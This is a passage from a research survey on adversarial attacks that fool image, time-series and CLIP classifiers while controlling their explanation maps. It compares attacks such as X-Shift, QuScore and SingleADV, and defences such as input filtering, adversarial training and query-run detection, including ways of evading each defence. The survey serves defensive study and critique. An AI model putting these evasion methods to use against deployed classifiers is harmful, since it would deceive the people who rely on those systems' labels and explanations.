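On LowVar, TSEF reaches an alignment of 0.545 with IG, which is nearly three times PGD's but far below the 0.845 TSEF reaches with TimeX++. IG does well on this dataset when there is no attack. Liu and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.869 for IG, although for a separately trained classifier.

The researchers attribute the difference to IG's path integration and its sensitivity to the baseline, but they test neither explanation. Path integration is a plausible cause. If the attacker moves a value by 0.1, the corresponding value halfway along IG's path moves by only 0.05, and near the baseline it hardly moves. Much of the sum therefore comes from points the attacker can barely influence. TimeX++, by contrast, computes its map from the altered series alone. IG's resistance also fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that IG's maps must register a confident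 wrong label.

### Newer classifiers and unseen models

The weakness extends beyond photographs and convolutional networks. The researchers also attacked TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained forecasting model, with TimeX++ as the interpreter. On the LowVar dataset, PGD, ADV² and TSEF all reached the chosen label more than 99.9% of the time, with alignments of 0.502, 0.776 and 0.795 respectively. ADV², an adapted image attack, thus did almost as well as TSEF, which was designed for time series.

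Only one experiment withheld the victim model from the attacker. The researchers made altered series using one classifier and interpreter, then submitted them to another pair trained independently. When the series were made with TimeX and submitted to TimeX++, 67.7% got the chosen label, and the alignment was 0.422. In the other direction, the figures were 66.9% and 0.361. The labels transferred fairly well, but the maps' alignment was much lower than under random changes, which gave 0.786 for TimeX++ and 0.632 for TimeX.

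The researchers leave a fully black-box version to future work. It might be easier than for photographs, because a LowVar series has only 400 values. By the formula from Xu and colleagues, a gradient direction estimated from 100 label-only probes would have a cosine of about 0.40 with the true gradient, compared with 0.02 for a colour photograph. BlackTreeS, an earlier attack included in the comparison, already estimates gradients from queries at selected time steps, but it is designed to change only the label. An attacker would still need maps from the victim or a good surrogate to control the explanation.

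### What counts as an explanation in CLIP

CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a vector, and does the same for each candidate caption. It labels the picture with the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The versions that Babadi and Karimipour attacked cut the picture into square patches and compute a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector for the whole picture, but they use only the summary vector to choose the label.

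The explanation is a map of how similar each patch is to a caption. If z_p is the vector of patch p and t_c is the vector of caption c, both scaled to length 1, the map is

$$m_c(p) = z_p \cdot t_c.$$

If the vector for "bench" is (0.6, 0.8), a patch with vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one with (1, 0) scores 0.60, so the first patch is brighter in the map. In CAM, the values in the map add up to the class score. CLIP has no such link between the patch similarities and the label, so an attacker has more freedom to change one without the other.

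These maps can mislead even without an attack. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), and again in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), that the maps tend to favour the background over the object. A map that highlights the wall behind a bench is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

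### X-Shift and its "grey-box" attacker

Babadi and Karimipour's attack, X-Shift, changes the explanation map but keeps the label. For example, the attacker could shift the map toward the text "ground" while the label stays "bench". The loss is lower when a chosen number of patches have a high similarity to "ground" and the rest have a low similarity. It also includes a penalty if the original label changes. The attacker repeatedly changes the pixels using the gradient of this loss and keeps only the largest changes.

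The method as printed is inconsistent. One term is meant to sharpen the map, but minimising it as written would spread the map out. The algorithm adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would fix this term but move the other terms in the wrong direction.

X-Shift is a white-box attack by the usual definition, though Babadi and Karimipour call it grey-box. They define grey-box access as the ability to run the model and obtain gradients for the input, without changing the model or seeing its training data. They also write that the attack "requires no access to model parameters or architecture", but computing these gradients normally requires the parameters, and computing the loss requires the patch vectors. They call the setting realistic because CLIP's weights are public.

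### Did the label stay, and did the map move?

The next table gives the IoU between the brightest patches before and after the attack, so lower values mean a larger change. The three models are versions of CLIP that differ in size and patch size.

| Pictures | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |
| MS-COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |

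Babadi and Karimipour conclude that an attacker can manipulate the explanations "arbitrarily", but these numbers don't support that. For a single picture, an IoU of 0.45 means that 62% of the brightest patches are still among the brightest, and an IoU of 0.867 means that 93% are. They also define the measure on the map for a "target concept", which elsewhere in the paper means the attacker's text. A user checking the label "bench" would look at the map for "bench", which may have changed by a different amount.

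The evidence that labels stayed the same is also weak. Babadi and Karimipour report that no caption's probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. But in a separate comparison on MS-COCO, one-step attacks changed probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0016 and still changed the label.

The way they calculate probabilities may explain this. CLIP normally magnifies differences between similarities before converting them to probabilities, but the formula in X-Shift's loss omits this step. Suppose there are 80 captions, and the correct one has a similarity of 0.30 while the others have 0.20. The correct caption's probability is then 0.0138, and it would fall only to 0.0125 if its similarity dropped to 0.20 too. A count of unchanged labels would be much more informative, but Babadi and Karimipour give one only for the separate comparison, where X-Shift preserved the label in both cases shown.

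That comparison also included PGD with pixel changes of up to 128 brightness levels, compared with 4 for X-Shift. PGD moved the maps more but also changed the labels, as it is designed to do.

Babadi and Karimipour also tested the attack with parts of the loss removed. The version without the map term should have changed the map least, but its IoU was the lowest of the three (0.724, compared with 0.786 for the full attack). They still say it barely altered the map. Two rows of results may have been swapped, though this would not explain all the numbers.

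### Transfer between versions of CLIP

Babadi and Karimipour also tested altered pictures on versions of CLIP not used to make them. The IoU was 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the original model. Pictures made on ViT-B/32 transferred best, and those made on ViT-L/14 transferred worst. They give no comparison with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to the attack, especially at 0.86.

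Sample pictures suggest that the attack also disturbs maps from three general-purpose interpreters. But Babadi and Karimipour consider these interpreters unreliable on CLIP even without an attack. They did not test *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), a gradient-based method designed for CLIP.

X-Shift extends explanation attacks to a model that can label pictures with any text, although its measured effect is modest. It uses gradients and patch vectors, which an attacker who could only send pictures and read caption scores would not have. If the service also displayed similarity maps, the attacker could try to estimate gradients from its replies, as AttaXAI does. Babadi and Karimipour tested neither kind of access.

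### Transformers that classify photographs

Two attacks on vision transformers, which classify photographs by comparing patches, come closer to black-box conditions. Both also change the label.

In *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, Zheng, Li and Liu describe A-SAGE, which makes a classifier return any wrong label while moving the explanation map from the object to the background. They made altered pictures with full access to one transformer, CaiT-S, and submitted them to other models without further queries. The transformer ViT-B mislabelled 79.4% of the pictures, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 49.7%. They say that the false explanations transfer too, but they measured map similarity only on models to which the attacker had full access, and show sample maps for the others.

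In *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025) present AdViT, which does use queries. It makes seeds on a surrogate transformer, then runs nearly the same genetic search as QuScore on them. They report a 100% success rate against ViT-B and ViT-L, with up to 76% confidence in the wrong label and maps close to the originals. Both models are also on the list of surrogates, so some tests may have used the same model as surrogate and victim.

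AdViT is good evidence that transformers with their own interpreters are vulnerable to query-based attacks. Like QuScore, however, it accepts any wrong label and does not use the victim's interpretation map to guide its search.

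## Defences and how far they were tested

Several papers that present attacks on an IDLS also test defences, usually in a way that favours the defender. The researchers compute altered pictures for an unprotected system, switch on the defence, and count how many of the same pictures still work. A real attacker who suspected a defence would redesign the attack to get around it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. A defence that works only against attacks not designed to evade it may offer little protection.

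### Filtering the picture

The defences that need the least computation alter each picture slightly before it is classified, to erase the attacker's changes. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few permitted values. Median smoothing replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and random resizing and padding (R&P) changes the picture's size and position a little each time.

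With 3 bits per colour, for example, only eight values are possible, about 36 apart. If an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 108, both values round to 109 and the change disappears. But 125 rounds to 109 and 133 rounds to 146, so the same change grows from 8 to 37. If the attacker ignores the rounding, a change of 8 crosses a rounding boundary for about one value in five. An attacker who allows for the rounding can concentrate on values near a boundary.

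The published results on filters look contradictory. The AdvEdge figures below come from tests in *Hardening Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov et al., 2024), and the others come from the papers on each attack.

| Attack | Filter | Result | Did the attack take the filter into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleADV | Two filters together | 7% to 13% of dogs become "goose" | No |
| AdvEdge | Median smoothing | 14% to 35% get a wrong label | Apparently not |
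| ADV², basic | 3 by 3 smoothing, used as a detector | Detector flags 98.6% (MASK) | No |
| ADV², adapted | 3 by 3 smoothing, used as a detector | Detector flags 16.5% (MASK) | Yes, through gradients |
| QuScore | One filter | 81% to 100% get a wrong label | Yes, through queries |

The ADV² researchers ran the most informative test, because they tried the same attack with and without adaptation. Their detector, feature squeezing, flags a picture if filtering changes the prediction too much. To get past smoothing, they added a term to the attack's loss that penalises this change. To get past rounding, they first used PGD to find a picture that worked after rounding. They then searched near the original for one with similar class probabilities. These are the detection rates on ResNet-50:

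| Filter | PGD | ADV² on MASK, basic | ADV² on MASK, adapted | ADV² on RTS, basic | ADV² on RTS, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 2 bits | 92.3% | 84.1% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 29.4% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 72.7% | 89.2% | 35.9% | 88.3% | 13.9% |
| 3 by 3 smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% | 16.5% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52.3% | 74.7% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 29.4% |

Non-local smoothing, which averages similar patches from across the image, was the least effective filter against the basic attack but held up best against the adapted one on MASK. Adapting the attack hardly affected its control of the maps. IoU went from 0.65 to 0.61 on MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 on RTS.

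QuScore adapts without such a redesign because its queries pass through the filter. The search keeps the altered pictures that most reduce the probability of the true class after filtering, so the attacker doesn't need to know which filter the service uses. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested four filters, one at a time, on Inception-V3 and VGG-19. The success rate was 96% to 100% under bit-depth reduction and median smoothing, 82% to 99% under R&P, and 81% to 99% under JPEG compression.

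Querying through the filter explains only part of QuScore's success. Under median smoothing and JPEG compression, the median successful attack still took five queries. This means that in at least half of the successful attacks, one of the five seeds fooled the filtered classifier before the genetic search began, even though the attacker had made the seeds without the filter. Success is also easier to achieve with QuScore than with SingleADV, because any wrong label counts.

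The filters may also cause some of the wrong labels counted as QuScore's successes. Under R&P, the attack took 77 to 249 queries on average on ImageNet, fewer than the 158 to 480 that Abdukhamidov and colleagues report for the same two classifiers without a defence. R&P is random, so the classifier can label the same picture differently from one query to the next, and QuScore stops at the first wrong label. The published results don't include a test that resubmits each finished picture several times to see how many of the wrong labels last.

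SingleADV's pattern, by contrast, is fixed before the filters are applied. Abdukhamidov and colleagues added the dog-to-goose pattern to 30 pictures and tested three pairs of filters on them. The fooling ratio was 0.13 (4 pictures) with bit-depth reduction and median smoothing, 0.10 (3 pictures) with R&P and bit-depth reduction, and 0.07 (2 pictures) with median smoothing and R&P. These counts are too small to rank the pairs. The true rate could plausibly be 5% to 30% for the first pair and 2% to 21% for the last.

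Pairs of filters are recommended because an attacker can adapt to a single filter, but the attack was not adapted to a pair in testing. An insider could recompute the pattern with both filters in place. An outsider would train a student model on labels from the filtered classifier, so the student would partly copy the filters' effects.

### Training the classifier on attacked pictures

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tried five defences against QuScore, and only this one greatly reduced the attack's success rate, to between 37% and 46%. The attack averaged 296 to 999 queries. The defence also lowered the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 71.3% to 60.1% for VGG-19 and from 76.6% to 67.3% for Inception-V3.

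Abdukhamidov and colleagues also report that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 20.5% for VGG-19 and 30.2% for Inception-V3. AutoAttack therefore fools these classifiers on about 66% and 55% of the pictures they would otherwise label correctly. QuScore does worse, possibly because its seeds come from ordinary surrogates, whose weaknesses an adversarially trained classifier may not share. An adaptive attacker could make the seeds on an adversarially trained surrogate, perhaps one from RobustBench, but they did not test this.

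Abdukhamidov and colleagues' results on two adversarially trained RobustBench models are much worse for the defender. QuScore fooled a ResNet-50 75% of the time and a WideResNet-50 93% of the time, with IoU scores of 0.85 and 0.88. It fooled the WideResNet-50 more often even though RobustBench measures that model as more robust, with 40.6% accuracy under attack compared with 29.2% for the ResNet-50. They don't explain this. The average query counts printed for the two models can't be right, so these results need repeating.

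The defences rank in the opposite order against AdvEdge, which sends no queries. Abdukhamidov et al. measured its success rates on ImageNet at 33% to 50% against adversarially trained classifiers, higher than against median smoothing. A defender who tested only AdvEdge would choose smoothing, which hardly affects QuScore.

For SingleADV, Abdukhamidov and colleagues designed a form of adversarial training that uses attribution maps. Write δ for a universal pattern, w for the classifier's parameters, L for its training loss, and m for the picture's map after thresholding at 0.3, so that every position is 0 or 1. The aim is

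$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}\left[L(w,\, x + m \odot \delta)\right],$$

where ⊙ multiplies position by position. Training alternates between changing δ to raise the loss and changing w to lower it. If a four-pixel picture has the map (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) and the pattern is (7, −7, 7, −7), the classifier trains on a picture altered by (7, −7, 0, 0). It therefore learns to resist changes in the areas that matter to its decision.

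On CIFAR-10, this training reduced SingleADV's fooling ratio from 0.69–0.87 to 0.13–0.17 across eight pairs of classes. On ImageNet, the ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.14 for panda to cat, from 0.75 to 0.15 for dog to goose, and from 0.69 to 0.14 for cup to wolf. In all 11 cases, the new ratio is 18% to 20% of the old one, a surprisingly narrow range for two datasets and two networks.

The ImageNet result is weak evidence because the attacker never adapted to the defence. To save computation, Abdukhamidov and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on patterns from their earlier experiments, then tested it with the same patterns. A classifier may learn to ignore the patterns it was trained on and still be vulnerable to new ones. For CIFAR-10, they don't specify whether they computed new patterns after the training. A proper test would run SingleADV again on the retrained classifier or, for a black-box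 attacker, on a new student model trained on that classifier's labels.

### Training that changes the maps

Adversarial interpretation distillation (AID), which the ADV² researchers proposed, leaves the classifier alone and retrains the interpreter. The interpreter has to be one that learns, such as RTS. During training, the defender repeatedly attacks the current version with ADV² and adds the loss

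$$\ell_{aid} = -\|g(x_\circ) - g(x_*)\|_1,$$

where x_∘ is the ordinary picture and x_* the attacked one. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the two maps move apart. The interpreter thus learns to draw a clearly different map when someone has attacked the picture.

The researchers compared RTS with and without this training. When they added random noise that made the classifier err, the interpreter's maps changed much more with the training than without it. ADV² also failed to keep the retrained interpreter's maps close to the originals, while the maps for ordinary pictures stayed almost the same as before the training. These tests used the same type of attack as the training, and the researchers didn't report a test with a differently designed attack.

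AID doesn't prevent misclassification, so it helps only if someone notices that the map looks wrong, usually without the original for comparison. It might be a bigger obstacle to a black-box attacker than it was to ADV², because a surrogate with an ordinary RTS interpreter would be a poor guide to the retrained one. The QuScore and SingleADV experiments don't include RTS, so they don't test this.

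Abdukhamidov et al. tested a method with the opposite aim, which trains the classifier so that an attack can't move its maps much. It penalises the largest value of

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|g_y(x) - g_y(\hat{x})\|_1 + \|g_t(x) - g_t(\hat{x})\|_1\right)$$

that an attack can produce. Here x̂ is the attacked picture, and g_y and g_t are the maps for the true class and the target class.

CAM shows why steadier maps should also mean steadier labels. A CAM map adds up to the class score, so the map must change by at least as much as the score. Suppose an attack changes a picture's scores from 5 for "dog" and 1 for "goose" to 2.9 and 3.0, which changes the label. The scores have moved by 2.1 and 2.0, so D is at least 2.05. In general, the label can't change unless D is at least half the true class's original lead.

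D compares each class's map with the same class's earlier map. This also avoids a weakness in the argument about integrated gradients, where the maps before and after an attack could look alike because they explained different labels. Abdukhamidov et al. report that, in a test with a Wide-ResNet and CAM on CIFAR-10, this training made both the labels and the maps more robust than ordinary training did. They caution that a practical system would have to balance robustness against accuracy and the computation required.

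### Several interpreters at once

The ADV² tests showed that adversarial images that preserve one interpreter's map often distort another's. Running several interpreters might therefore expose an attacker who had prepared for only one. But interpreters often produce different maps for ordinary images too, so the defender would still have to decide which differences are suspicious.

One defence is to train a detector on the maps. Abdukhamidov et al. made AdvEdge pictures aimed at either Grad or CAM and computed both interpreters' maps for each picture. They stacked the two maps like the colour channels of an image and passed them through a VGG-16 network. A second program then used the network's features to separate attacked pictures from ordinary ones. Each experiment used 2,000 attacked and 2,000 ordinary pictures. They also tried three interpreters, and call the results promising.

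*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) presents another detector, X-Ensemble, whose design was described in an earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020). For each interpreter, a separate neural network uses the interpreter's map to classify the picture as an attack or not. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, combines the networks' outputs. The researchers tested X-Ensemble on three image datasets and five types of attack, and added a component that tries to restore attacked pictures.

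They argue that the random forest makes the detector itself harder to attack, because the forest has no gradient to follow. This would hinder ADV², but HopSkipJump and QuScore need no gradient from the victim. If the service refused pictures that the detector flagged, an attacker using either method could treat each refusal as a failed attempt and keep searching.

An adaptive attacker with full access would add a term for every interpreter to the ADV² loss:

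$$\ell_{prd}(f(x), c_t) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, \ell_{int}(g_k(x; f), m_k).$$

The ADV² paper raises this possibility and leaves it to future work. Abdukhamidov and colleagues do the same for SingleADV and suggest that the extra computation would discourage attackers, but they didn't measure it. SingleADV's attacker would do the extra computation once for each pattern, while the defender would have to run every interpreter on every picture, and MASK alone takes about 300 steps.

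The AdvEdge detector also faced an easier test than this, because each attack controlled only one of the maps that the detector examined. Abdukhamidov et al. found that AdvEdge's maps transfer to other interpreters better than those of ADV², which weakens the main argument for using several interpreters. An outsider would have a harder task than an insider, because they would have to guess which interpreters the service runs and imitate all of them on a surrogate.

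### Returning less information

A service can also limit what each query reveals. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, remark that truncating the class probabilities or adding noise to them easily defeats attacks that rely on scores. They don't test this, and it is only partly true of QuScore. Without probabilities, the genetic search would have no way to compare candidates. But the seeds need only a label, and the seeds accounted for at least half of QuScore's successes in the main experiments.

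Withholding scores and returning only labels would not weaken SingleADV, whose student already learns from labels alone, or DBAA, which Zhan and colleagues designed for a classifier that returns only labels. AttaXAI would lose the scores that it tries to hold constant, although an attacker might manage by checking only that the label stays the same. eXIAA could no longer get the runner-up class from the victim.

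Hiding the maps would stop AttaXAI in its published form and force an eXIAA attacker to get a map from a surrogate. It would not affect QuScore or SingleADV, which never use the victim's maps. It would also take the explanation away from honest users, unless the service could show it only to staff who check decisions.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

Most query-based attacks send many nearly identical pictures, which a service can look for. Blacklight, an earlier detector, rounds the pixel values, cuts the picture into short windows and computes a code for each window. It flags a query if too many of its codes match those of past queries. Lee and colleagues changed one random pixel in each window by the size of a rounding step, which changes the codes but hardly alters the picture. This let the Boundary Attack evade Blacklight at its recommended settings.

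Lee and colleagues' detector shifts the rounding boundaries by a secret random amount and rounds some values up at random, so an attacker can't easily predict the codes. It has a second stage because similar pictures are often harmless. Frames from a security camera, for example, share most of their background. They reason that the classifier's probabilities for such frames should vary without a pattern, whereas an attacker's queries build on earlier replies and gradually shift the probabilities.

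They test for this with the Ljung–Box statistic, a standard measure of whether successive values in a series are related:

$$Q = n(n+2) \sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\rho_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Here n is the number of queries, ρ_k is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart, and h is the largest gap considered. Suppose the probability of "dog" falls by the same amount with every query, and h = 1. After 5 queries, ρ_1 is 0.4 and Q is 1.4. A value at least that large would occur by chance about 24% of the time. After 15 queries, ρ_1 is 0.8 and Q is 11.7, which would be reached by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The detector applies the test only once it has at least 15 similar queries.

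Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera frames. They repeated this for five attacks, including HopSkipJump. The table gives average rates on ImageNet:

| Detector | Attack queries flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

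If the 6% is a share of the ordinary queries, it means about 420 false alarms for 50 attack queries. The printed definition makes it a share of the flagged queries, but then the two rates in each row would have to add up to 100%. At that rate of false alarms, a service that banned users after a single flag would ban many innocent ones.

The detector was also tested against OARS, an adaptive attack that probes it to learn how much random noise a query needs to avoid detection. This took so much noise that the attack no longer produced a working adversarial image. An attacker might instead target the second stage by mixing in similar but useless queries to disrupt the trend in the probabilities.

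On ImageNet, the detector recognised an attack after 45 queries on average. HopSkipJump would still be in its first round by then, which takes more than 100 queries. The next table gives the likely effect of each limit on the attacks. Only the HopSkipJump entry in the last column has experimental support.

| Attack | Return only labels | Hide the maps | Block runs of similar queries |
|---|---|---|---|
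| HopSkipJump | No effect | No effect | Stops it in the first round |
| DBAA | No effect | Unknown | Probably stops it |
| QuScore | Disables the search but not the seeds | No effect | Stops long searches but not the seeds |
| SingleADV with a student | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| AttaXAI | Removes the scores from its loss | Stops it | Probably stops it |
| eXIAA | Hides the runner-up class | Forces the use of a surrogate's map | No effect |

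AttaXAI sends up to 50,000 similar pictures, but it is also designed to keep the scores constant, so the second stage might find no trend. SingleADV's student needs labels for up to 1.3 million different photographs, so a cap on the number of queries would limit it better than a search for similar ones. None of these query limits would protect a classifier that runs inside a phone app, such as Bei Ke's.

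## How black-box and white-box attacks compare

In the table below, "full" access means access to the parameters and gradients, and "original" means the map of the unaltered input. The first five attacks use the victim model's gradients, and the other five use only its outputs.

| Attack | Classifier access | Interpreter access | Surrogate needed | Target class | Source class | Target map | Queries | Success | Map similarity |
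|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV² | Full | Full | No | Chosen | Any | Original or chosen | None | 96–100% | IoU 0.65 (MASK), 0.93 (RTS) |
| AdvEdge | Full | Full | No | Chosen | Any | Original | None | 100% | Closer than ADV² in the same tests |
| SingleADV | Full | Full | No | Chosen | One | Original | None | 74% | IoU above 0.6 (CAM, Grad), much lower (MASK) |
| TSEF (time series) | Full | Full | No | Chosen | Any | Chosen | None | 85% on LowVar | AUPRC 0.85 (TimeX++), 0.55 (IG) |
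| X-Shift (CLIP) | Gradients, patch vectors | Same | No | Label kept | Any | Map for a chosen text | None | No full count | IoU with original 0.45–0.87 |
| DBAA | Labels | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Chosen | Any | Original | Not in abstract | High, no figure | High IoU, no figure |
| QuScore (ImageNet) | Scores | None | Yes, with interpreter | Any wrong label | Any | Original | Median 5, average 158–480 | 95–100% | Median IoU above 0.8 |
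| SingleADV with a student | Labels | None | Yes, with interpreter | Chosen | One | Original | Up to 1.3 million, once | 30–50% on a phone app, 60% on ResNet-50 | IoU above 0.6 on ResNet-50 |
| AttaXAI | Scores | Returned maps | No | Label kept | Any | Chosen | 50,000 | Label always kept | Squared error 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ (VGG-16, ImageNet) |
| eXIAA | Scores | Returned maps | No | Label kept | Any | None, any change counts | About 51 | No count of labels | Map changes by 67–129% |

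The table leaves out AdViT, A-SAGE and SAFARI, which all accept any wrong label.

### What an attacker loses without gradients

A white-box attacker can choose both the label and the explanation map, succeed almost every time, and send no queries before submitting the final image. None of the well-documented black-box attacks does all of this. QuScore doesn't let the attacker choose the label, and AttaXAI and eXIAA don't change it. SingleADV with a student model still tries to get images of one class labeled as another, but it fails more often. DBAA may be an exception, but its abstract gives no figures to support this.

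SingleADV comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Abdukhamidov and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with CAM under both kinds of access. With full access, the fooling ratio was 75% to 86% for the three pairs of classes, averaging 80%. It was about 60% when the attack went through a VGG-16 student, so losing the gradients lowered the fooling ratio by roughly 20 percentage points. This is only a rough estimate, because they picked the classes for the student test at random and may have used a different pair.

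The number of queries depends mainly on whether the attacker has a good surrogate. AttaXAI has none and sends 50,000 queries per picture. Dombrowski and colleagues used exact gradients to minimise the same kind of loss in about a thirtieth as many steps. QuScore runs most of its attack on a surrogate, so it needs a median of only 5 queries.

Preserving the map also seems to take more queries. Abdukhamidov and colleagues cite 98 queries against VGG and 130 against Inception-V3 for earlier query attacks that ignore the map. QuScore averaged 158 to 180 against VGG and 363 to 480 against Inception-V3. The Inception-V3 figure is about three to four times as many, though they call the increase "slightly more".

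An attacker who uses a surrogate needs fewer queries but can't check the victim's map. In all the published tests that measured this map for QuScore and for SingleADV with a student, the surrogate had the same interpreter as the victim. ADV² did worse with a wrongly guessed interpreter in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so the similarity scores in these two rows are best cases.

### Success rates that measure different things

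ADV² and QuScore have almost the same success rate, but ADV² must make the classifier output one chosen label, while QuScore succeeds with any wrong label. QuScore's 95% success rate therefore does not show how often it could make the classifier output a particular wrong label, such as "tractor" for a photo of a dog.

The attacks also differ in how much they can change the input. ADV² and QuScore can change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels, SingleADV by up to 7 and X-Shift by up to 4. At the setting used for the table, eXIAA can change a value by 15 levels. AttaXAI has no limit, and TSEF limits changes to 10% of a signal's range, which can't be converted to brightness levels. Attacks with the same limit can still change an image by different amounts. QuScore, at least in its 2022 version, changes every value by the full 8 levels, while ADV² can leave many values almost unchanged.

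The choice of test pictures matters too. Zhang and colleagues used any picture that the classifier labelled correctly, while the QuScore tests also required a confidence above 60%. This filter probably makes QuScore look slightly worse, since it removes pictures that are already close to another label. But it may also remove pictures with untidy maps, which would make the map scores look better.

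Few tests run several attacks on the same system, though such tests would settle much of this. Researchers have compared ADV² with AdvEdge and TSEF, QuScore with BASES and the Hybrid Attack, and SingleADV with the attack by Akhtar and colleagues. None of these comparisons includes two black-box attacks that both try to control the map. An attack's results can also change a great deal when it is rerun, as ADV²'s confidence scores did in the AdvEdge tests.

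### How good is an IoU of 0.6?

Most of these papers treat an IoU above 0.5 as a sign that a person inspecting the map would not become suspicious. That threshold comes from object detection and was not designed to measure suspicion.

Broad maps can pass this threshold by chance. Suppose two maps each mark a share p of the grid, in unrelated places. They then have about p² of the grid in common, and together they cover 2p − p², so

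$$\mathrm{IoU} \approx \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

If two unrelated maps each mark 20% of the grid, their IoU is about 0.11 on average. It rises to 0.33 at 50% and 0.67 at 80%, so two maps that each cover more than two thirds of the picture will on average pass the 0.5 test without any effort by the attacker. Real maps probably overlap more, because photographers tend to put the subject near the centre. CAM is especially prone to this problem because its maps are coarse and often highlight a large area.

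An IoU score therefore needs a baseline from an attack that ignores the map but uses the same classifier, pictures and pixel limit. Zhang and colleagues' PGD runs on ResNet-50 provide one, with an IoU of 0.21 for MASK and 0.29 for RTS. ADV² closed 56% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score for MASK, and 90% for RTS. These gains are too large to come from accidental overlap.

Zhang and colleagues report that ADV²'s IoU was more than 40% higher than PGD's for all four interpreters. This relative gain doesn't establish that PGD's IoU was low. If an attack's IoU were 0.70, for example, the baseline's could be just under 0.50, and an attacker who ignored the map would almost pass the plausibility test too.

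BASES is a less exact baseline for QuScore, because the two differ in more than how they treat the map. AttaXAI has no baseline. The baseline for eXIAA is random noise, which changed the maps on the ResNet-18 almost as much as the attack did.

Averaging over thresholds, as in the QuScore and SingleADV tests, avoids picking a convenient threshold but can hide a failure. The two 4 by 4 maps in the first section, where the bright area moves one column to the right, show how:

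| Threshold | IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 |

The average score over the nine thresholds is 0.56, which passes, but the maps fail at the five thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8. The low thresholds raise the average because they include nearly every cell, and the score at 0.9 is perfect because only one cell is left in each map.

An average over pictures can also hide failures. If 60 of 100 attacked maps match the originals exactly and the other 40 don't overlap them at all, the average IoU is 0.60. An attacker would want to know how often the same picture gets both the target label and an acceptable map, but the published averages don't give that rate. If 74% of pictures get the target label and 74% keep an acceptable map, anywhere from 48% to 74% could have both.

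### Do people notice?

Using maps as a safeguard assumes that a person would spot a strange one. None of the attack papers tests this, although Abdukhamidov and colleagues write that SingleADV's MASK maps can deceive experts who check them. A direct test would mix maps from attacked and ordinary pictures, withhold the originals and ask people which maps look wrong.

The nearest experiment is in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020), where the explanations are named concepts that a program can check against the label, rather than attribution maps. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether someone had altered a picture. They did little better than guessing when the attack changed only the label, but detected it much more often when it also kept the explanation consistent with the new label, because the attack then had to change the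 picture so much. This suggests that an explanation that is hard to keep consistent with the label can force an attacker to make visible changes. The finding may not apply to attribution maps, which ADV² preserved within the same small limit on pixel changes as an ordinary attack.

An ordinary attack can also produce a map that makes the wrong label more convincing. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), workers who saw whole attacked pictures agreed with 22.01% of the network's labels. In one picture labelled "jeep", the attack shifted the explanation to a red cross, which supports the wrong label. The paper concludes that explanations reduce the impact of such errors on users. This could be a disadvantage for security, because a person who sees a reason for the wrong label may be more willing to accept it.

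Studies without an attacker give mixed results on how much maps help. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) used difficult pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong without any tampering. Maps helped participants catch the classifier's errors, and helped more than example pictures did. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) compared groups of participants online. Maps made with LRP helped them learn which features the network responded to, but were of very limited help in predicting its output on new pictures, and people who can't predict a network's output are poorly placed to recognise when that output is odd.

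Other studies measure whether people like or trust a map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 pairs of pictures and gradient maps on whether the map explained the decision sufficiently and whether it made them trust the label. High trust is useful only if the label is correct, and an attacker who preserves the map is trying to make people trust a false label.

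Automated scores may be a poor substitute for such studies. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) lists Biessmann and Refiano's experiment on faces, in which automated measures diverged from how well people could interpret the maps. Biessmann and Refiano also found a risk that people would repeat the AI's errors when an explanation was easy to use.

### Do automated detectors notice?

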